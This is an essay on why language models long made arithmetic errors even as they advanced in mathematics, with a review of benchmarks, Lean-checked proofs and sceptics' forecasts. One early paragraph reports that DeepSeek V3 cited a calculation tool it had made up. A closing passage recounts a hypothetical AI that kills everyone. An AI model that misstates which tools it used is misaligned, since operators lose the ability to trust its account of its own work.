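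Bie and colleagues accept that tools could probably fix the errors they found in addition. But they use arithmetic as a convenient way to study weaknesses that nobody can fully predict, and they doubt that fixing these one by one will lead to a reliable general-purpose system. Boykis (2024), in *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*, similarly argues that people give language models such tests to find out whether they can reason, not because they need a replacement for a calculator.

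The objection to fixing weaknesses one by one is strong against a calculator, which only helps with a few operations. It is weaker against code execution, because a model that can run programs can carry out any procedure it can write down exactly, on inputs far longer than it could handle by itself. For multiplication, though, the model only has to write the multiplication sign, because Python already contains the method. Writing the sign shows that the model knows which operation to use, but not that it could carry the operation out itself.

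That gap matters when a model calculates without calling a tool. In one of Davis and Aaronson's problems, GPT-4 treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26. They also found that GPT-4 could sometimes, but not reliably, recognise a nonsensical result from a plug-in, and that it was poor at finding the cause.

Marcus's view falls between the two sides. He has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and he and Davis called the plug-ins a crude version of that idea, but they complained that GPT-4 used the tools badly.

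A test of the whole system should use the same tools its users have and include questions where the need for a calculation is easy to miss. How often the model calls the calculator on these questions matters as much as the calculator's accuracy. If a bookkeeping assistant totals 10,000 invoices and skips the calculator for 1% of them, 100 totals depend on the model's own arithmetic. The operator could use a log of tool calls to find which totals to check. The assistant's own account of which tools it used isn't enough, since DeepSeek V3 cited a calculation tool it had made up.

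Testing the model on increasingly long numbers with its tools switched off would show whether the model itself has a general procedure. A low score would show the bookkeeper how far to trust the 100 totals that don't go through the calculator, but not how many invoices will be wrong overall, because most of them do.

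## How did models' mathematics advance while their arithmetic stayed unreliable?

In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of a set of high-school competition problems. By November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude had released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Between those dates, leading commercial models still got long additions wrong when they answered directly.

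Models' successes in mathematics and failures in arithmetic occurred under different conditions. The models that did well at mathematics wrote out their working, often for hours, and many could also run programs.

### A forecast that failed within a year

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, each with a final answer that a program can check. The best model tested, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, got 6.9% right without a calculator. GPT-3 did slightly worse.

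"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" extended the trend from smaller to larger models and estimated that scoring 40% on the dataset would take about 10^35 parameters, some 570 billion trillion times as many as GPT-3 has. It concluded that relying on scale alone was impractical and that progress would probably need new methods.

Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the benchmark, then commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected scores of 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. On 30 June 2022 Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%.

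Minerva had 540 billion parameters, only about three times as many as GPT-3. Google had trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and it wrote out its working and used no tools. It also solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer. It scored 33.6% with a single attempt per problem, so this voting accounts for a good part of the result. The estimate of 10^35 parameters assumed that only model size would change, but Minerva also differed in its training data and in how it produced its answers.

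### Olympiad medals and FrontierMath

MATH checks only the final answer. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for high-school students, must write full proofs for six problems worth seven points each.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. Unlike a chatbot, the systems needed people to translate the problems into a formal language first, and they then searched for proofs that a program could check. Two mathematicians graded the results.

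In 2025 OpenAI and Google each reported that a model had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs, while the competition's coordinators graded those from Google's model.

Bie and colleagues compare these medals with the failed additions in their own tests. The contrast is real, but it is between different models working under different conditions. The medal-winning models had four and a half hours for each set of three problems, while the models adding numbers were told to write only the answer.

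FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, has harder problems than the Olympiad, with definite answers that a program can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Between them, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, since a model that could solve only the sound problems would have scored far above 5% on the earlier version. But Epoch usually lets models write and run Python during the test, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can calculate by itself.

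### Did slips in calculation still spoil the answers?

A small test with a detailed record can show what went wrong in a model's incorrect answers, which a high score can't. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini (at its high setting), in June 2025. He reused three problems from his earlier tests and wrote the rest, aiming for questions that a good but not outstanding mathematics student could solve.

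o3 scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how much credit its partial answers deserve. o4-mini scored 65%, or about 83% with ChatGPT's web search option turned on. Leaving aside a question that o3 first misread and then solved, the three sets of answers contain 17 that were wrong or incomplete. Most of these had nothing to do with calculation:

- All three confused being directly above 40 degrees north with crossing the plane through that circle of latitude, which a satellite does at a different time.
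- Two gave only the positive solutions to a problem whose text included an example with a negative number.
- All three said that the crossing point of two lines could lie anywhere from left to right, although a sketch makes it fairly clear that it can't.

o3's answer to a probability problem came closest to a slip in calculation. The correct formula is 2ε/(4 − ε²), where ε is a small positive number, but o3 gave ε(3ε − 2)/(18(2 + ε²)). For ε = 0.1, the correct probability is about 5%, while o3's formula gives about −0.5%, which is impossible for a probability. Even this mistake may lie in how o3 set up the problem, because Davis describes parts of its answer as incoherent.

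Some of the problems did need careful calculation. One required the highest latitude on a circle drawn on a sphere, both as an exact expression with nested square roots and in degrees to at least four digits. All three models got it right. They also solved a pendulum problem on which an OpenAI model had reversed a sign in Davis's 2024 test.

So calculation errors were no longer a main cause of wrong answers at this level. But the test doesn't show that the models had become better at arithmetic. OpenAI had trained both models to use tools, including Python, and Davis could not tell what ChatGPT did to produce its answers. He found no clear reason why web search should help with geometry, and with only 20 problems, part of the difference may be luck.

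### The research claims of 2026

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first solved a fairly well-known open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Larger claims followed in the autumn.

Many of them rest on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such a way that a computer can check every step. By late November the main claims stood as follows:

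| Date | Claim | Formal check | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: fluid equations with an outside force can break down | Yes, in Lean | Whether the separate written proof is correct |
| 6 October | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts on hundreds of problems | Many, but not all | The manuscripts without a Lean proof |
| 26 October | OpenAI: Kakeya conjecture proved in every dimension, Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved | None reported | Review by experts |
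| 26 October | OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory exists | Lean code released later | Whether this is the kind of existence the problem asks for |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge with Claude: Riemann Hypothesis | Yes, confirmed by outsiders | A readable explanation |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster: fluid equations can break down without an outside force | Incomplete | A numerical certificate that the proof needs |

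The September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents, copies of a model working together, found a proof after 88 hours. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. People chose which versions of the problem to try, moved agents from other problems to this one, and passed useful ideas between groups.

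The proof covers a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the version without one. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof an AI model had produced, if it held up. Human checking was much slower than the Lean check. Shortly after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper.

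### What a Lean check covers

In October a problem came to light in the relation between the paper and its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the two do not contain the same proof. They explain how this can happen with a small example. Someone wants to prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

and argues that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is false, as x = 0 shows: the expression is 1, but the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the false argument into Lean, it wrote a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, which says nothing about the argument the user had started with.

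One mismatch between the paper and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof is in an estimate that bounds the size of one function by the size of another and its derivatives. The estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper but five in Lean, which makes the Lean result weaker. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI confirmed that the written proof and the code don't match, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore well supported, but the written proof needs the same review as any other paper.

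OpenAI's October manuscripts are harder to judge as a group. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the published results came from one agent answering one prompt. The release covers hundreds of problems that the model solved or made progress on, so OpenAI seems to have published nothing from most of the attempts.

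The Yang–Mills claim faced a different difficulty. Yang–Mills theory is a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, and the prize problem asks for a proof that it exists and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed only existence. It at first withheld its 1,147-page proof and left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. After the committee released Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, objected that the official problem explicitly excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle that dispute, which is about whether the theorem answers the prize question.

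The strongest verification is that of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They confirmed four things:

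1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof passes several checking programs, some of them by outside contributors and in different programming languages.

An error would have to get past all of these checkers. Alpöge contributed to the proof by choosing the approach and steering towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he does not yet fully understand the result. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the Clay Institute will consider a prize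 only once mathematicians have generally accepted a published solution and at least two years have passed.

### Why the two abilities can come apart

People learn arithmetic first and build advanced mathematics on it, so Bie and colleagues find it strange that models can do advanced mathematics but still make arithmetic errors, although they accept that this isn't a contradiction. Part of the gap disappears when models do both kinds of task under the same conditions. GPT-5 got nearly all of Kreitner and colleagues' multiplications right once it reasoned at length. The rest has several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

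**Mathematics often avoids long calculations.** One of Davis's problems asks for the remainder when 13 to the power 11^4628 is divided by 37. The exponent has 4,820 digits, but nobody needs to write it out. When powers of 13 are divided by 37, the remainders repeat every 36 steps, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 36 matters. When powers of 11 are divided by 36, the remainders repeat every six steps, and 4,628 is two more than a multiple of six. So 11^4628 leaves the same remainder as 11² = 121, which is 13. The answer is therefore the remainder when 13^13 is divided by 37, which is 19.

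All three models got this right. Davis's own published solution wrongly gives the remainder of 13^18 as 1 instead of 36, but his final answer is correct. A mistake in the middle of a mathematical argument is sometimes harmless, whereas a wrong digit in a sum always makes the answer wrong.

The closest thing to a controlled test of this explanation is GSM-Hard, a set of word problems that Gao and colleagues rewrote with large numbers. When Codex wrote out its working, it did much worse on these than on the originals, so at least in 2022, long calculations did cause wrong answers when a problem required them. Some proofs still require such calculations. For example, Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes paper depends on a numerical certificate, which is better left to a program.

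**A model can check its working and try again.** Checking helps with proofs for the same reason as with long multiplications. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one wrong 10% of the time. Without any checking, it would almost never get the whole proof right. If a program such as Lean rejects every wrong step and the model gets up to five independent attempts at each, the chance of finishing the proof becomes

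(1 − 0.1^5)^100 ≈ 99.9%

A model that writes a 50-digit sum directly gets one attempt at each digit and no check.

Researchers have tested this explanation more thoroughly than the others. Minerva gained almost 17 points on MATH from voting over many attempts, and longer reasoning raised the multiplication scores of every model that Kreitner and colleagues tested with both shorter and longer reasoning. Selection also has an effect, because OpenAI could leave out the problems its model failed to solve, while an arithmetic test counts every failure.

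When reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to hard problems, it encourages any working that leads to the answer, including checking and starting over. It gives the model little practice at writing a long sum in one go.

The evidence for this is thin. Among the small models that Bolton and colleagues tested on direct multiplication, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had special training in mathematics, and it got fewer products right than the smaller, general-purpose Qwen3.5-0.8B. That fits the explanation, but the general-purpose model was also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematical training. Dalton compared stages of training within one model, Olmo 3, and found that later training mainly improved the steps the model wrote, but the study covered only sums of up to six digits.

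**Developers probably rarely train models to add long numbers directly.** Companies don't publish how much direct arithmetic their training contains, but they have little commercial reason to add more, since a model that can run Python doesn't need it. Bie and colleagues think that training aimed at arithmetic could probably fix the errors they found, though they didn't try it. McLeish and colleagues had already shown that small networks trained only on sums can add 100-digit numbers directly, so the architecture can learn the skill. No one has tested whether a general-purpose model could learn it without losing other abilities.

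## What did sceptics infer from arithmetic errors, and were they right?

A language model's wrong sums can seem to support four quite different conclusions:

- Language models can't do arithmetic reliably.
- They haven't learned a general procedure for it.
- They will never be good at advanced mathematics.
- They aren't dangerous.

Evidence for one of these inferences does not necessarily support the others. The best-known sceptics argued mainly about reliability and procedures, though some also made broad predictions about reasoning and human-level AI.

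Unreliability was the easiest of the four to demonstrate. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) lists multiplying large numbers among the tasks that ChatGPT and most other large language models struggle with. ChatGPT gave 164,079,320 for 16 × 38 × 42 × 22 × 20 × 19, which is 23% below the correct answer of 213,480,960. The newer models that Bie and colleagues tested on long sums were still unreliable when they answered directly. But GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right when it reasoned at length, so "language models can't do arithmetic" is too broad unless it specifies the conditions.

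### "Three plus five equals"

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" because its training data consists only of form, that is, text without its meaning (quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, 2021).

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the text five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other was a scene from a story with no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns from text alone.

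GPT-3 refuted this the same year. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and with examples in the prompt it added two-digit numbers perfectly. The test was also weak evidence about GPT-2. Bender and Koller used a 774-million-parameter version on a public website, and nothing in the prompt showed that they wanted a correct sum rather than a story. GPT-2 may well have been unable to add, but we can't tell from five such continuations whether it couldn't add or didn't recognise the question.

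The main argument doesn't depend on the appendix. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* finds the argument convincing under some definitions of "meaning" but not others. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, then even a translation program that has built a detailed internal model of the world from text works without meaning. On this definition, a model's sums, right or wrong, wouldn't show whether it understands numbers. The paper also objects to later work that cites Bender and Koller as if they had found a specific fault in recent models that better training might fix.

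In a May 2020 post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's arithmetic tests were hard to interpret, even when GPT-3 got the sums right. A model that knows ordinary addition shouldn't need 50 solved examples, nostalgebraist reasoned, since the last few could only rule out "Trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time". A model with a general ability to work out new rules could use the examples, but it should also cope with invented kinds of arithmetic. nostalgebraist saw few reasons to expect that from a language model and thought subtle memorisation more likely.

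Wu and colleagues later ran a similar test, asking GPT-4 to add in base 9. Worked examples more than doubled its accuracy, so GPT-4 could learn an unfamiliar rule from them to a considerable extent. But GPT-4 was a much newer model, so the result doesn't show that nostalgebraist was wrong about GPT-3.

### Forecasts about GPT-4

Before GPT-4 came out, users of the forum LessWrong discussed its likely limits in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*. One commenter said they would be surprised if it could multiply five- or six-digit whole numbers with more than 90% accuracy, but expected it to be "pretty good at addition". In a similar discussion, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* (2022), someone predicted that GPT-4 would fail at five-digit multiplication by getting the middle digits wrong.

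Both forecasts held for GPT-4 without tools. It scored 6.64% on five-digit multiplication in the MathGLM comparison that Marcus cites, and Dziri and colleagues measured 59% on three-digit multiplication. OpenAI's models got the first and last digits of a product right much more often than the whole product. GPT-4 was good at addition, as the commenter had expected. Within months of its release, however, it could reliably multiply eight-digit numbers with a plug-in, and the commenter hadn't specified whether a calculator would count.

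Another participant in the first discussion estimated how large a model would need to be. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters had roughly tripled accuracy on two-digit multiplication, from 10% to 30%. The participant assumed that each further increase of the same proportion would triple it again, and that a model with 100% on two-digit problems would get about 10% on five-digit ones. Reaching 90% on five digits would then take three more increases:

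175 billion × (175/13)³ ≈ 430 trillion parameters

The participant rounded this to 400 trillion and offered to bet one dollar at even odds that GPT-7 would do the multiplications needed for a tax return with 90% accuracy.

GPT-5 could already multiply at that level when it reasoned at length. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's size, but GPT OSS 120B, which is smaller than GPT-3, scored 87.2% on the same test. Like the estimate for the MATH benchmark, this one failed because it assumed that only size would change. Others in the discussion had suggested that a new architecture, a new tokenizer or training on computer-generated multiplications might help.

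So the pessimists were right about GPT-4's multiplication, but that told them little about how long the weakness would last.

### An approximation or a procedure?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a well-known version of the claim that models learn no procedure. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier that labelled three rooms on a floor plan with the same area, although their areas were different. Chiang wrote that GPT-3 could produce "a superficial approximation of the real thing, but no more than that" from examples of arithmetic.

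For GPT-3 this was mostly right. It got much worse on longer sums, and a version trained on code failed in an unfamiliar format.

Marcus made a similar argument in October 2023 about MathGLM, the model trained on 50 million calculations. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, far more than ChatGPT or GPT-4, but did worse as the numbers grew. Marcus took this as a sign that the model was generalising by similarity to its training examples. He concluded that language models "on their own remain stuck", though "some kind of hybrid may well work". He compared the argument with one that he and the psychologist Steven Pinker had made in the early 1990s about English verbs. They proposed that children learn irregular past tenses partly by similarity but regular ones by an abstract rule, which the neural networks of the time couldn't learn.

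Marcus used a pocket calculator as his standard, which makes the decline in accuracy on longer problems seem like stronger evidence than it is. A person who knows long multiplication but makes occasional slips also gets fewer of the longer problems right, so the decline alone doesn't show that a procedure is missing. GPT-3's abrupt failure on numbers larger than the sizes it had trained on, where it was nearly perfect, is stronger evidence for Marcus's view.

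It's also unclear what "learning the procedure" should mean, because GPT-4 could state a procedure that it couldn't carry out by itself. *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (2023) describes GPT-4 as understanding Karatsuba multiplication, a fast method that splits large numbers into smaller parts, but needing "some hand-holding" to use any multiplication algorithm correctly.

The argument went too far as a claim about neural networks in general. McLeish and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and the transformers could then add 100-digit numbers. The researchers had to mark each digit's place for the networks, so Marcus could reasonably reply that people had supplied part of the abstraction. But the networks still learned how to add from examples.

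### Do errors have to accumulate?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, based his best-known argument on how language models produce text rather than on arithmetic errors. The models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the tokens before it. In a 2023 post, LeCun applied the formula for long calculations to whole answers. The chance that an answer is correct is then (1 − e)^n, where n is the number of tokens and e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. He used the formula again in a July 2023 talk, according to Demin's notes, in *Objective-Driven AI*. Better training could make e smaller, but LeCun thought that solving the problem would require models that aren't autoregressive.

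Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real errors are independent, permanent and equally likely at every token. If they were, the chance of a correct answer would fall to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. That is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%.

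The multiplication results from Kreitner and colleagues allow a rough check. GPT-5 wrote 8,749 tokens per problem on average and got 97.8% right. If one wrong token always ruined the answer, its error rate would have to be about

1 − 0.978^(1/8749) ≈ 0.00025%

or one token in 390,000. When the same model answered almost immediately, it got only 14.2% right. The tokens of a direct answer are harder, so the two error rates needn't be equal. Still, it seems much more likely that GPT-5 made mistakes in its working and corrected them, or that many of them did no harm.

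One commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argued that a model reasoning in writing can revise a wrong answer, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter considered this enough to refute LeCun.

Another participant thought that a different problem remained. Even if a model can correct facts, its text may gradually become unlike anything people write. If p is the process that produces human text and q is the model, then a typical model text of n tokens is less probable under p than a typical human text by a factor of about

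exp(−nτ), where τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

Here H is the average unpredictability of each token, and D measures how far the model's predictions differ from human text. If τ is positive, the model moves further from its training data as its answer gets longer, to where it has no examples of how to continue. The post's author replied that text can be improbable as human writing and still be true and coherent, so a model can reason well without being a perfect copy of a person.

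The discussion also suggested that a very large collection of model mistakes followed by corrections could teach a model to recover, but one participant thought such a collection was "unlikely to ever exist". Reinforcement learning made such data less necessary, because a reasoning model practises on text it has written itself, including its mistakes, and gets a reward if the final answer is right.

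*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the formula depends on a strong assumption, the independence of errors. *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (PPC Land, 2025) quotes him still repeating the conclusion in September 2025.

That conclusion hasn't held up for multiplication. Open reasoning models such as GPT OSS 120B still generate one token at a time, but they multiply far better when they write more. The formula works better for direct answers, where a model can't go back and correct its mistakes. It fits the errors Bie and colleagues found at close carries fairly well.

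A second prediction is harder to judge. LeCun (2023) wrote in October that the models' limited reasoning and planning "will not be fixed by making them bigger and training them on more data". Their reasoning has since improved greatly, but developers also changed how they trained the models and let them write out long working, so he may have been right that size and data weren't enough.

### Failures that kept being fixed

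The blogger Scott Alexander thought that sceptics were relying on failures that would soon disappear in bigger models. In *My Bet*, he described a recurring cycle in which a company releases an impressive model and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics look for new ones.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* in June 2022 that performance on the examples had improved but the underlying faults remained. He argued that models were still unreliable because they lacked an understanding of the physical and social world. His collaborator Ernest Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed if the newer one had got worse at others. Davis found a much smaller improvement on their full set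 of questions.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he disagreed with Marcus about what such failures would mean. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and reasoned better, and Alexander didn't see how anyone could infer from this that the improvement would stop short of human ability. He used arithmetic as one example. He has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head, even though the human brain is in some ways a supercomputer, and he felt "a sort of kinship" with GPT as it slowly learned to multiply longer numbers.

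Marcus titled his next reply *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and answered "Probably so". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the subject with both men. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), he wrote that Marcus's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems from Marcus that GPT-3 had failed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* traces this pattern back to January 2020, when Marcus published problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve; two years later, GPT-3 could solve most of them.

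Marcus continued to find the same kind of fault in newer models. In October 2024 he pointed out in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* that even o1 got worse at multiplication as the numbers grew, and he concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on this foundation. By then the length at which models started to struggle had risen from about four digits to nine, and it soon reached thirteen. Marcus was right that there was still a limit, though it kept moving, as Alexander had said.

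In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, published in June 2025, Marcus considered the objection that people make mistakes too. He answered that this is why people invented calculators, and that nobody should want an artificial general intelligence that fails to "carry the one". A calculator is right at any length it can display, so by that standard any model that sometimes fails can seem to confirm his view. The standard is sensible for a product, but it doesn't settle whether a model has learned a procedure, since people who have learned one sometimes forget to carry too.

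The same article contains better evidence for him. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven and 255 for eight. If the chance of error per move stayed the same, 80% success with seven discs would become about 64% with eight. Claude's success rate fell much further, so either its moves became less reliable or it stopped working through them all, much as Dalton suspected when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less on very long multiplications.

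### Are models with tools the hybrids Marcus wanted?

Marcus had never ruled out all systems that include a language model. In 2022 he made an exception for models combined with symbolic systems, and in 2024 he called such combinations "likely a necessary condition for going forward". He used the term symbol manipulation to mean working with variables and general operations on them, as in algebra and ordinary computer programs.

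A reasoning model that runs Python literally fits this description, and so does one that submits its proofs to Lean. If these systems count as hybrids, Marcus was right that hybrids could work. Running code made Gemini 2.5 Pro far more accurate at adding long numbers, and Lean provides the strongest evidence for several mathematical results of 2026.

If successes with tools count as evidence for hybrids, then language models "on their own" should be judged without tools. OpenAI's model used no tools when it reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models "remain stuck", even though they still struggle with very long sums.

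Marcus gave tool use only limited credit. In June 2025 he described writing Python as the best case, said models didn't always reach it, and added that "even this is not reliable". Models do sometimes skip the tool or miscopy its result, but these are faults of a hybrid system, not evidence about a language model working alone.

The same ambiguity affects one of Alexander's forecasts. In 2022 he gave a 66% chance that the first widely accepted artificial general intelligence would descend from models like GPT-3 without people deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system that Marcus wanted. The outcome could depend on whether a Python interpreter counts as such a system.

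### How the predictions turned out

| Who and when | Claim | What would have refuted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | "Three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model | A model trained only on text that can add | Wrong, as GPT-3 showed the same year |
| nostalgebraist, May 2020 | There are few reasons to expect strong abstract reasoning from a language model | Success with unfamiliar rules | Doubtful after GPT-4's base-9 results, and later models reason much better |
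| Commenter in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* | GPT-4 won't exceed 90% on five- or six-digit multiplication | A score above 90% | Right without tools, wrong with a calculator |
| Marcus, June 2022 | He and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day | Few or no failures | Almost certainly right, but Alexander didn't take the bet |
| Chiang, February 2023 | GPT-3 only approximates arithmetic | Accurate answers on longer numbers and in new formats | Mostly right |
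| LeCun, 2023 | Errors accumulate with length, and only a model that isn't autoregressive can solve this | An autoregressive model that does better when it writes more | Wrong as a general rule, useful for direct answers |
| LeCun, October 2023 | Size and data won't fix limited reasoning | A fix from size and data alone | Unclear, because training methods changed too |
| Marcus, October 2023 | Language models alone "remain stuck" | Advanced mathematics or reliable long arithmetic without tools | Wrong about mathematics, partly right about arithmetic |
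| Marcus, October 2023 | A hybrid may work | Continued failure with symbolic tools | Right, if models with Python or Lean count |
| Marcus, October 2024 | Nobody can build reliable agents on this foundation | Agents that meet an agreed standard of reliability | Too vague to judge, because he gave no standard |

Sceptics were more often right when they described how a particular model performed under particular conditions than when they predicted what a whole class of models could never do.

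### When does a simple error predict a harder failure?

Nobody in the table specifically predicted that bad arithmetic would rule out advanced mathematics. The closest was Marcus, who wrote in June 2025 that systems unable to solve an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi weren't going to "solve physics". The inference from bad arithmetic to bad mathematics is still worth examining because it usually holds for students, who learn addition long before calculus.

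A language model doesn't learn mathematics in that order. Its training text contains proofs and sums side by side, and it may learn to use an idea in algebra without ever learning to add forty-digit numbers in one go. An error on the easier task predicts failure on the harder one when three things are true:

- The harder task requires the same operation.
- The model has to carry it out under the same conditions.
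- Nothing catches the mistake.

All three were true of Codex on GSM-Hard, where large numbers made word problems much harder for it even when it wrote out its working. They are often false in advanced mathematics, because a proof may need no long calculation, and when it does, the model can use a program or check its work.

Bayes' rule shows how much an arithmetic error should count. Compare the hypothesis that language models will never do advanced mathematics ("never") with the hypothesis that they eventually will ("eventually"):

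new odds = old odds × P(errors | never) / P(errors | eventually)

Suppose a sceptic starts with even odds between "never" and "eventually". If arithmetic errors are certain under "never" and 90% likely under "eventually", seeing them raises the probability of "never" only from 50% to about 53%. In 2020 nobody knew how likely the errors were under "eventually". They now seem to have been very likely, since the developers of medal-winning models were still releasing models that got long sums wrong.

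A failure is more informative if it persists after serious attempts to fix it, so a single unsuccessful prompt, like the one in *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, is weak evidence. Dziri and colleagues had better grounds for their doubts, though they too had tried only some ways of training a model. Length generalisation is still a problem, but it tests whether a model has a general procedure, not whether it can find a proof.

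### From bad sums to safety

In 2023 Marcus wrote that people should never trust language models on their own, because the models had failed to learn multiplication. In 2025 he doubted that anyone could achieve safety or alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) without reliability, and he didn't want to entrust "global infrastructure or the future of humanity" to a system that can't do arithmetic.

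Cal Newport, a computer scientist, has made a related argument about planning rather than arithmetic. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, he contrasts language models with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, which must have simulated the consequences of opening the pod bay doors. He argues that models like GPT-4 will never be able to look ahead in this way because their architecture doesn't allow iteration. The passage doesn't claim that the models are harmless. It also leaves out written working, which lets a model build on its earlier steps.

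Marcus was mainly concerned about people relying on a system that makes mistakes. A system could also be dangerous because it is good at something harmful, and arithmetic errors are poor evidence against that. Alexander argued that such a system could do harm whether or not it was truly intelligent. He imagined a future "GPT-X" that kills everyone, and alien archaeologists who later conclude that it had no true intelligence and was only matching patterns from the lives of Alexander the Great and Caesar.

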